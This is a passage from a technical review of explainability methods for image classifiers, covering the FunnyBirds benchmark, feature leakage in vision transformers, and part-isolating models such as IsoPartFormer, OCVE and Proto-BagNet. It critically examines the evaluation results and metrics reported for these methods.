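The comparison doesn't show that the part names are right. Swapping the labels "head" and "tail" on every part heatmap would leave the merged heatmap, and therefore all three scores, unchanged. The comparison also provides little evidence about the percentages. A simple way to test them would be to merge the heatmaps again with equal weights. If the scores stayed the same, the measured drops would be adding nothing to the merged heatmap.

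Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, merge concept heatmaps in a similar way. They weight each concept by the relative drop in confidence when they zero the pixels where its heatmap is above its mean. Before adding the heatmaps, they multiply each one by the classifier's evidence for the class at each location, so a region that shows the concept but doesn't support the class contributes little. They also don't divide the weights by their sum, so the merged heatmap stays faint if no concept matters much.

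A merged heatmap doesn't show whether the names are correct, so both papers check them separately. Dibitonto and colleagues use the detectors' F1-scores and the hand-drawn part boxes. Elisha and colleagues measure the average cosine between a concept's direction in the network's feature space and the features of test regions that show the concept. The direction for "floppy ears", for example, should point towards regions with floppy ears. The measure doesn't include regions that show other concepts, so it can't rule out that the same direction also points towards dogs' noses.

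### OCCAM against CE-FAM

Russo and colleagues used a simpler test to compare OCCAM with CE-FAM, which locates any concept a user types in. They removed each concept's region in the same way for both methods and measured the effect on the classifier. The test used 15,380 pictures from Broden for each of three networks. The average and maximum drops in the table are percentages of the original confidence.

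| Measure | Network | CE-FAM | OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | ResNet50 | 44.2% | **47.2%** |
| | ResNet18 | 49.1% | **51.8%** |
| | ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | **49.7%** |
| Maximum drop | ResNet50 | 84.1% | **93.9%** |
| | ResNet18 | 87.8% | **95.9%** |
| | ViT-B/16 | 87.0% | **96.2%** |
| Largest change in log-odds | ResNet50 | 3.37 | **4.57** |
| | ResNet18 | 4.80 | **6.56** |
| | ViT-B/16 | 5.08 | **6.76** |

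OCCAM had the larger effect in all nine comparisons. The pictures in the table make up 81% of Broden's 18,901 validation pictures, so they are roughly the ones that both methods could handle. (OCCAM could handle 99.6% of the pictures and CE-FAM 82.0%.)

OCCAM's larger drops are hard to interpret because its masks may simply be larger. Its language model often names the whole object, as it did with the macaw. Russo and colleagues excluded masks that covered at least 99% of a picture, but a mask covering 95% would still count and would disrupt almost any classification. They record a measure of mask area for every concept but don't report it in this comparison.

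The maximum drop also tends to rise with the number of concepts a method tests. If drops were random numbers between 0% and 100%, the largest of three would average 75% and the largest of six would average 86%, while the average drop would stay at 50%. In the table, OCCAM leads by 8 to 10 points on the maximum drop but by about 3 on the average drop. Testing more concepts per picture or including one mask of the whole object could produce this pattern.

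Even with masks of equal size, a larger average drop wouldn't necessarily mean a better explanation. If someone suspects that a horse classifier relies on fences, it is useful to test the fence and find no effect, but that result lowers the average drop. A method that tests only the whole horse would have a much larger average drop, even though it reveals much less about what the classifier relies on.

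In CE-FAM, Kuroki and Yamasaki measure a concept's contribution by replacing the channels that matter most to it with the layer's average value, one channel after another, and recording how much the class score falls. They acknowledge that no ground truth exists for such contributions, so they checked their measurements only on examples.

In one example, ResNet50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. CE-FAM found that "yellow" counted strongly against "indigo bunting", and covering the yellow areas made the network give the correct answer. This helps explain the mistake, but in OCCAM's test, a concept whose removal raises confidence in the class adds zero to the average drop.

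### FunnyBirds: pictures with removable parts

Hesse and colleagues designed FunnyBirds to provide the missing ground truth, or at least an estimate of it. They modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings in 3D, then randomly picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as the classes. Every bird has the same plain body, while the background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, and a human expert classified 97.4% of the test set correctly.

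The researchers removed a beak by rendering the scene again without it, so there was no hole to fill. They also removed between zero and five parts at random from the birds in half of the training pictures. If the remaining parts fit three classes, they treated all three as equally correct during training. The classifiers therefore learned what incomplete birds look like, which should prevent most of the missingness bias that a grey patch causes.

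The true importance of a part is the fall in the class's logit when the part is missing. To compare an explanation with this measure, Hesse and colleagues convert it into part scores with two *interface functions*. One adds up the heatmap's values inside each part's outline, which they widen slightly to include the edges. The other lists the important parts, which are those whose share of the heatmap's total exceeds a threshold. They choose this threshold automatically for each method, to balance finding the relevant parts against including irrelevant ones.

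Six tests, which the researchers call protocols, use these scores and lists:

| Protocol | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | Do the important parts include a set that is enough to identify the class? |
| Preservation check | Does the predicted class stay the same if only the important parts remain? |
| Deletion check | Does the predicted class change if the important parts are missing? |
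| Distractibility | Does the list leave out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%? |
| Single deletion | Do the part scores rank the parts in the same order as the falls in the logit? |
| Target sensitivity | For two other classes that each share a different pair of parts with the bird, does each explanation favour the right pair? |

Distractibility is included because an explanation that lists every part would do well on the three checks above it. The *completeness* score is the average of distractibility and the mean of those three checks. The *correctness* score is single deletion, and the *contrastivity* score is target sensitivity. The overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

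Single deletion uses Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and rescales its average over the pictures to between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

Suppose removing parts shows that their true order of importance is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, while a heatmap ranks them wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet. Then $\rho$ is 0.8 and the picture's score is 0.9. A random order scores 0.5 on average, so a correctness of 0.6 is a weak result.

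### How the 24 pairs scored

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 pairs of a network and an explanation method. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its derivative. Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline picture to the real one, and its "absolute" version ignores their signs. Rollout and Chefer LRP are methods for transformers. The last four networks in the table have built-in explanations. BagNet, for example, scores small patches separately and combines the results with a linear classifier. ProtoPNet compares patches with examples, called prototypes, from the training pictures.

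| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| | Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| | Input×Gradient | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | LIME | 0.91 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
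| | Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| | Input×Gradient | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| | LIME | 0.86 | – | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| | Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
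| | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| | Input×Gradient | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| | Rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | – |
| | LIME | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| BagNet | Its own | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos network | Its own | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | Its own | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ProtoPNet | Its own | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The dashes mark tests that don't apply. The original table gives these tests zeros and includes them in the overall scores, so LIME appears to fail, with a score of about 0.30. Rollout can't produce separate explanations for different classes. For LIME, Hesse and colleagues used only a yes-or-no map of important regions, but LIME calculates a weight for each region, so a different interface function could have given it part scores.

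Correctness was the weakest area. Excluding ProtoPNet, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, which correspond to average rank correlations of 0.02 to 0.58. The methods were usually better at finding a set of important parts than at ranking them. Giving each part a percentage, as HOLMES and OCCAM do, claims more than ranking the parts, so these results are a reason to treat such percentages with caution.

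The results also depended on the network. Grad-CAM had the best overall score on VGG16 but did much worse on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, its contrastivity of 0.48 was no better than chance, so its heatmaps for two classes didn't reliably favour each class's own parts. HOLMES combines Grad-CAM with VGG16, so the HOLMES results might not carry over to other networks.

Small differences in the table may not be meaningful. When Hesse and colleagues trained some of the networks a second time, the overall scores changed by up to 0.039. Scores on individual protocols changed more, by as much as 0.126 for the transformer's deletion check. Using 2,500 test pictures instead of 500 changed the overall scores by less than 0.01.

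FunnyBirds can also be used to check whether an explanation matches the same part across images, since a deletion curve would miss mismatches. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing that a patch of the picture resembles a prototype. Of 1,000 such patches, only 510 touched the same part as their prototype, and about a quarter touched no part. Another method proposes region swaps between two birds that would change the predicted class. For pairs in the same pose that differed in about four parts, it proposed an average of 2.75 swaps that didn't involve the same part in both birds.

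### The assumption that parts act one by one

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth, which comes from the single deletion protocol, assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately. The real network may not do this. BagNet comes close because it evaluates small patches almost independently, and they suggest this as one reason for its high score.

A network trained on FunnyBirds can benefit from combining parts, because when one part is missing, the other four are usually enough to identify the class. Given how the researchers chose the 50 classes, a bird without its tail should still fit only one class about 86% of the time, and a bird without its eyes about 96% of the time. (These figures are calculated from the number of variants of each part and are not results from the paper.) A network could therefore use the tail and still recognise the bird easily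 without it.

This can make two protocols disagree. Suppose the tail or the wings alone would identify a class, and the network can use either. Removing either part alone may then lower the logit by less than 5%, in which case distractibility counts both as unimportant. An explanation that lists the tail passes the controlled synthetic data check, because the tail is enough to identify the class, but loses points for distractibility.

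The 5% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because logits have no natural zero. A fall in a logit from 10 to 9.4 is a 6% fall. Adding 10 to the logits of all classes leaves the softmax confidence unchanged but turns the same fall into 3%, which would make the part "unimportant".

### Later results on FunnyBirds

ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 should have looked suspicious, because a random order is expected to score 0.5. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) found an error in the published code for the ProtoPNet experiment, which they describe in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*. Fixing it raised correctness from 0.24 to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56. The overall score, calculated with the original formula, rises from 0.48 to about 0.69, level with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. The claim that ProtoPNet ranks parts poorly therefore resulted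 from the error.

They also objected to the interface function. Hesse and colleagues had converted each match with a prototype into a box, while most other methods kept their detailed heatmaps. In one example, a box around nearly the whole bird gave the eyes an importance of 333, although the underlying similarity map gave them zero. Opłatek and colleagues used the similarity maps directly, with the corrected code:

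| Measure | Boxes | Similarity maps |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Single deletion | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The boxes had done better on the first three measures because they marked too many parts as important. With the similarity maps, ProtoPNet's single deletion score is higher than any in the original table. The same network and prototypes can rank quite differently depending on how the tester turns them into part scores. Hesse and colleagues had warned that there may be no single correct interface function and that different types of explanation should be compared cautiously.

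Researchers still use the benchmark. Elisha and colleagues include it among their tests of ConEx. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) follows the original procedure for heatmaps, in which a part counts as important if its share of the heatmap's total exceeds a threshold, and tries thresholds from 1% to 50%.

A method that renders the bird without each part and reports the fall in the logit would get a perfect single deletion score, because it would repeat the measurement that defines the right answer. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) therefore treats the original protocol mainly as a check that the methods work as intended. Its main comparison tests how well explanations predict the effects of two other changes, inpainting a part and replacing its texture.

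HOLMES wouldn't automatically get a perfect score on FunnyBirds, because it covers a part with a grey patch of fixed size instead of rendering the bird without it. Dibitonto and colleagues tested it only on photographs. On FunnyBirds, a tester could compare the drop in the classifier's output from each grey patch with the drop from removing the part, then repeat the comparison with a mask that exactly outlines the part. Together, the results would show how much of the error comes from the mask's location and how much from the grey fill.

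## Testing whether evidence credited to a part comes from that part

An explanation can outline a bird's beak exactly and still credit the beak with evidence that comes from the legs. This problem, known as *leakage*, arises because many methods read a part's evidence from the features at the part's position, and in a network's later layers those features describe much more than the part.

In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring cells, so the area of the picture that can affect one cell grows from layer to layer. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives this area as 427 × 427 pixels in ResNet-50, which is larger than the whole picture at the usual input size of 224 × 224. Vision transformers mix information sooner, because their self-attention layers update each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the picture. The beak's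 token can therefore take in information about the legs in the first layer.

As a result, a detector can report a beak that is covered. Suppose a gull has orange legs and a grey patch over its beak, and a feature representing "orange" is 1 for the legs' token and 0 for the beak's. If the beak token's new value is 70% of its own value plus 30% of the legs' value, it becomes 0.3. A detector that reports an orange beak for any value above 0.2 will report one here.

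Leakage most undermines models that explain themselves by adding up evidence from parts, such as ProtoPNet. It is less of a problem for HOLMES, GEPC and OCCAM, which change the pixels and run the whole classifier again. Their confidence drops reflect the covered pixels and the fill, whatever the features at the beak's position contain. Leakage can still put HOLMES's mask in the wrong place, because its heatmaps come from late features.

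### How specific are a part's features?

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured leakage using attributes of known parts, such as bill colour. They divided each picture into parts and averaged the network's features inside each part's mask. For each part, they then trained a linear layer to predict the attributes of all the parts from that part's features, including bill colour from the wing's features.

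*Part specificity* is the advantage of the right part over the wrong ones. For the attributes of part $g$, let $K_g^+$ be the masks that match the part and $K_g^-$ the other masks:

$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k \in K_g^+} \mathrm{mAP}_g^k - \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k \in K_g^-} \mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

Here $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$ is the mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the features in mask $k$ predict those attributes. If the wing's features predict the bill's attributes as well as the bill's own features do, the specificity is zero.

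A low value doesn't prove leakage, because birds with black wings may also tend to have black bills. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with attention between different parts blocked in every layer, which removes leakage but preserves real correlations.

| Network | Birds, normal attention | Birds, parts kept apart | Faces, normal attention | Faces, parts kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
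| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

All seven transformers tested in both versions became more specific when the parts were kept apart. On faces, specificity rose by a factor of 4 to 15. On birds, the factor ranged from 1.2 for MAE to 3.7 for DINOv3, so the paper's summary of "around 3×" fits only the upper end. The researchers suggest that birds gain less because their colours really do occur together, whereas wearing a hat has little to do with smiling.

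They also tried chest X-rays, where the attributes are findings such as fluid around a lung. They checked how often the part that best predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked for it. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays, the overlap rate averaged over ten findings was 53% with normal attention and 62% with the parts kept apart. A model they trained to find its own parts and read each one separately reached 76%, compared with 58% for a version without the separate reading. The second comparison is less convincing, because any overlap counts as a success and the separate reading led to larger masks.

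Like the success of a part detector, low specificity shows what information the features contain, not what a classifier does with it.

### The isolation audit

In November 2026, *Keeping Parts Honest* tested whether classifiers depend on the leaked information. Its isolation audit takes a classifier with region-based explanations and passes each region through the network alone, deleting the tokens of all other regions rather than painting over them. If the classifier relied on the evidence inside its regions, its accuracy should stay about the same.

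The audit also includes a test on pixels. Let $e_n(x)$ be the evidence that the classifier reports for region $n$ in picture $x$. Let $x_n$ be the picture with every other region removed, and $x_{-n}$ the picture with only region $n$ removed. The two measures are

$$\text{changed} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_n) - e_n(x)|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}, \qquad \text{left} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}$$

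Suppose a classifier assigns evidence of 5 to a bird's beak and 3 to its wing. When each part is shown alone, the beak gets 3 and the wing gets 2, so the evidence changes by 2 + 1 = 3 out of 8, or 38%. The classifier still assigns 4 to "beak" when the beak is covered and 2 to "wing" when the wing is covered, so 6 out of 8, or 75%, of the evidence remains.

The table shows results for CUB, the image dataset of 200 bird species. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT are versions of ProtoPNet for transformers, PDiscoFormer learns a fixed set of parts, and SOP ("sum of parts") processes groups of features separately by design. The accuracies after retraining come from versions whose last layers learned to work with isolated regions. The last two columns use the average colour as the fill.

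| Model | Original accuracy | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained | Evidence changed | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |

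Apart from SOP, the part- and prototype-based models lost between 33 and 82 points of accuracy. A fifth model, not in the table, also lost 33. ProtoViT fell almost to the 0.5% expected from guessing. With six parts that together cover the whole bird, its accuracy was 44.8%, so the size of the loss also depends on which regions the model is given.

These losses probably overstate how much the classifiers need leaked evidence. A network trained only on whole birds may do badly on a lone wing because the input is unfamiliar, as ResNet-50 did with black squares. Retraining PDiscoFormer's last layers recovered all but 3.7 points of its loss. The accuracies don't show whether the original did worse because isolated parts were unfamiliar or because it relied on leaked evidence that the retrained version learned to do without. Retraining recovered much less for ProtoPNet and its two relatives, so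 their regions don't seem to hold enough evidence in a form these designs can use.

The pixel measures have a weakness too, because the paper attributes the evidence left after a part is removed to the rest of the picture. A score that was always 5 would keep 100% of its evidence without any leakage, and would change by 0% when everything else was removed. ProtoViT comes fairly close to that pattern, with 83% left and 10% changed. ProtoPNet gives clearer evidence of leakage, because half of its evidence changes when the other parts are removed.

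### A classifier built from isolated parts

The same paper introduces IsoPartFormer, which is built to pass the audit. It separates the bird from the background and divides it into six parts, without using any part labels. Each part then goes through a transformer alone, with its position measured from its own centre. The model compares the resulting features with a learned prototype of that part for every class. It also processes each of the 15 pairs of parts together, since some evidence lies in a combination. The logit of class $c$ is the sum of all these terms:

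$$z_c = \sum_k z_c^{(k)} + \sum_{u<v} z_c^{(uv)}$$

To check the explanations, the researchers covered each part in 200 bird pictures and compared the effect with the contribution that the model had claimed for the part. The rank correlation was 0.94, while the other models in the comparison reached at most 0.34. (An ablation table in the paper gives 0.90 for the full model.)

The design makes a high correlation likely, because covering the beak can change only the beak's term and the five pair terms that include it. The result is still useful, since a user can predict what an edit to the picture will do. In another test, the researchers replaced one part with the same part from a bird of a different class, and the terms for the other parts changed by at most 0.044.

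Isolation accounts for much of the improvement. In a version with a frozen transformer, isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Fine-tuning the transformer with normal attention lowered the correlation to 0.31, so ordinary training seems to encourage leakage. But isolation isn't enough by itself, since SOP leaks very little and its correlation was only 0.04.

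IsoPartFormer is 0.7 to 3.2 points less accurate on birds, aircraft and cars than the same model with normal attention. Its average over eleven collections was 94.3%, slightly above the 93.7% of the best model that leaks. That lead depends on IsoPartFormer's larger transformer, since a version the same size as the leaking model averaged 93.0%.

The part terms also contain some information about the whole bird. The program that draws the part masks takes the entire picture as input, and each part's term is multiplied by the share of the bird that the part covers, which depends on the size of the other parts. Both can carry less information than attention, but they mean the terms are not strictly "computed only from the part".

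### Reading each part from its own crop

OCVE, the road-sign and bird system of Ngo and colleagues, isolates parts more simply. One network locates the five parts of a FunnyBirds bird. A separate small network then classifies each part from a crop in which everything outside the part's mask is grey. It labels the part either as a particular variant, such as the second type of beak, or as unseen. If the labels fit exactly one class in the ontology, OCVE issues a *certificate* for that class. Otherwise it abstains.

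The main test used classes that were missing from training. In each of three rounds, the researchers held out 10 of the 50 classes but kept every type of beak, wing and other part in at least one remaining class. A system that identifies parts correctly can recognise the new birds from the ontology, whereas one that has learned which parts usually go together will tend to misclassify them as familiar birds. In one example, a new class differed from a known class only in its wing. A joint concept model, which uses one network to predict all five parts from the whole picture, predicted the wing that usually goes with the bird's beak and certified the known class.

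The measure $\lambda$ captures this kind of copying. For two parts $i$ and $j$, say beak and wing, let $\tilde{a}_j(a_i)$ be the wing that most often accompanied this beak in the training classes. The test uses only birds whose true wing is a different one:

$$\lambda_{j \leftarrow i} = P\big(\hat{a}_j = \tilde{a}_j(a_i)\big) - P\big(\hat{a}_j = \tilde{a}_j(a_i) \mid i \text{ covered}\big)$$

Here $\hat{a}_j$ is the wing that the model reports. If the model infers the wing from the beak, covering the beak should make the copied answer less common. The final $\lambda$ is the average over all ordered pairs of parts.

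For the joint model, $\lambda$ was 0.055, meaning that covering the other part reduced copied answers by 5.5 percentage points. This is a large reduction, since only 12% to 16% of the readings were copied answers to begin with. For OCVE, $\lambda$ was −0.004, which is practically zero.

The difference in errors was much larger. When OCVE certified a class for one of the new birds, it was wrong 0.4% of the time (14 of 3,274 certificates), while the joint model was wrong 93% of the time. OCVE also certified slightly more of the pictures, 52% compared with 46%.

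Another test resembles the opening example of the covered beak. Ngo and colleagues covered a part, leaving visible evidence that fitted several classes, so the correct response was to abstain. OCVE still named a single class in 2.3% of these pictures, compared with 60% for the joint model.

### How much of this is due to leakage?

The joint model's 93% error isn't entirely due to reading from the whole picture. The error fell to 60% after the researchers retrained the model on visible parts only and used OCVE's locator to flag missing ones.

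A further comparison used five separate networks, one per part, that each saw the whole picture. Trained and checked in the same way, they were wrong 5.6% of the time, about ten times as often as OCVE. Yet their $\lambda$ was at most 0.008, so a $\lambda$ near zero doesn't make a model's readings reliable. Grad-CAM's brightest point lay on the right part in 86% of these networks' correct readings and in only 30% of their wrong ones. This correlation may be a clue to the remaining errors, but the researchers don't claim to know why training on whole pictures produces them.

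Strict isolation wasn't necessary either. When OCVE's readers were given crops three times the width of the part, with nothing greyed out, the crops contained 2.7 other parts on average, and the error was still only 0.8%. Learning from a window centred on the part seems to be what helps, even if the window contains other parts.

### Where OCVE fails

FunnyBirds is a favourable setting because its birds are synthetic and its ontology has no errors. On photographs of traffic signs whose combinations of shape, colour and symbol were missing from training, 67% of OCVE's certificates were wrong, compared with 99.8% for the joint model. These errors remained after the researchers corrected the table of signs, and most came from misread pictograms, especially rare ones.

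Part of the problem was that the square crop for the pictogram also included the slanted edges of triangular signs, which leaked information about the frame. On upright triangles, 94% of the wrong pictogram readings were pictograms that had appeared with the same frame in training, compared with 0.7% on square signs, whose edges lay outside the crop. A round crop without frame edges reduced the error among certificates from 67% to 47%.

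The results on signs also showed a weakness in OCVE's measure of support for a certificate, the number of readings that rule out the nearest rival class. If the ontology is right, a certificate with a count of two can be wrong only if at least two parts were misread, which should be rare. On FunnyBirds, none of the 1,195 certificates with a count of two or more was wrong. On unseen signs, all 29 with a count of two were wrong. The same network read both the pictogram and the text, so the two readings didn't provide independent support, and in 16 of the 29 cases it misread both.

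The advantage was modest on real birds. CUB has no table with one correct variant per part, so the researchers accepted a species only if dropping any one body region left the answer unchanged. Among 50 unseen species, 17.7% of the accepted answers were wrong. At the same coverage, the error rate was 24.0% for an attribute-prototype model and 34.3% for a model that read all the attributes from the whole bird. When the researchers greyed out the head, the prototype model's confidence became a better guide to which answers to trust than the region-dropping test.

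For classes seen in training, the ontology brought no gain, since an ordinary classifier had already learned which parts go with which class. Isolation also lowered accuracy on these classes. On FunnyBirds, OCVE classified 60.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 69.6% for the joint model. Some pictures had missing parts, so even a model that identified every visible part correctly and guessed among the remaining classes would reach only about 72%. But on complete birds, the gap between OCVE and the joint model was wider, at 82% against 93%.

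### Covering the reported regions in retinal scans

The medical example is Proto-BagNet, which Djoumessi and colleagues trained to recognise drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans. It limits leakage by using a BagNet. Each feature in this BagNet depends on a patch of only 33 × 33 pixels of the 496 × 496 scan. The model compares these patches with ten prototypes, five for drusen and five for healthy tissue, and classifies the scan using the five best matches for each prototype.

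The researchers first masked everything except the reported patches, which make up at most 22% of a scan. The model still separated diseased from healthy scans with an AUC of 0.992, the same as before masking. They then covered the patches for one prototype at a time. Covering drusen patches in diseased scans lowered the predicted probability of drusen by 0.42 on average, and covering healthy patches in healthy scans raised it by 0.27. The fill used to cover the patches couldn't have caused both changes by always pushing the model towards one answer, but it could have by pulling every prediction towards the middle.

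An ophthalmologist had marked the drusen in 40 scans. In these scans, 84% of the patches that the model matched to its disease prototypes contained drusen, so most of the patches were medically relevant as well as important to the model.

Proto-BagNet's accuracy was 96.8% on the test scans, compared with 99.4% for a ResNet-50. The overall difference is small, but Proto-BagNet missed more of the diseased scans, about 15 of 248 compared with about two for the ResNet-50, judging by the recall figures. The approach also suits drusen unusually well, because they fit inside a small patch. A disease that shows in the overall shape of the retina would need larger patches, which would make the explanation less precise.

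### Building from parts or explaining an existing classifier

A new classifier with better explanations is of little help to someone who has to judge one already in use. IsoPartFormer's explanation of a bird's label applies only to IsoPartFormer, even if the existing classifier gives the same label. Covering parts and measuring the effect is still the more direct test of the existing classifier, despite the problems with masks, fills and interchangeable parts. The isolation audit can be added only if the classifier reports evidence for regions, which an ordinary VGG16 doesn't.

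In a new system, isolating parts removes the doubt about whether the evidence credited to a part comes from that part. The loss in accuracy depends on how much useful evidence lies outside the part. When Aniraj and colleagues made their trained model predict attributes from isolated parts alone, its mean average precision hardly changed for birds (34.7 to 34.2 on a scale of 100) but fell from 72.0 to 63.5 for faces. On chest X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.876 to 0.810, which would be hard to accept in a clinic. The model also processed fewer than half as many images per second. Adding predictions from ordinary features more than made up the lost accuracy, but those features carry information from outside the part, so only some of the decision is then guaranteed to come from the credited parts.

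These designs also differ in whether their explanations name the parts. OCVE names them, which requires part masks in training and a correct ontology. IsoPartFormer needs neither, but its six parts have no names, so a user has to look at the pictures to work out that one of them is the head. In a pilot study in *Keeping Parts Honest*, 33 participants correctly predicted IsoPartFormer's decision 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT and 38.4% for Grad-CAM. The paper reports a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer.

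With the horse in front of the fence, a model like IsoPartFormer would discard the background before classifying, so the fence could affect the label only if the program that separates the horse from its surroundings left a rail attached. This protects against one kind of false evidence, but it also removes background that may be a legitimate clue. On STL-10, a collection of everyday objects that includes ships and aircraft, IsoPartFormer reached 98.6%, while the best model with access to the background reached 99.7%.
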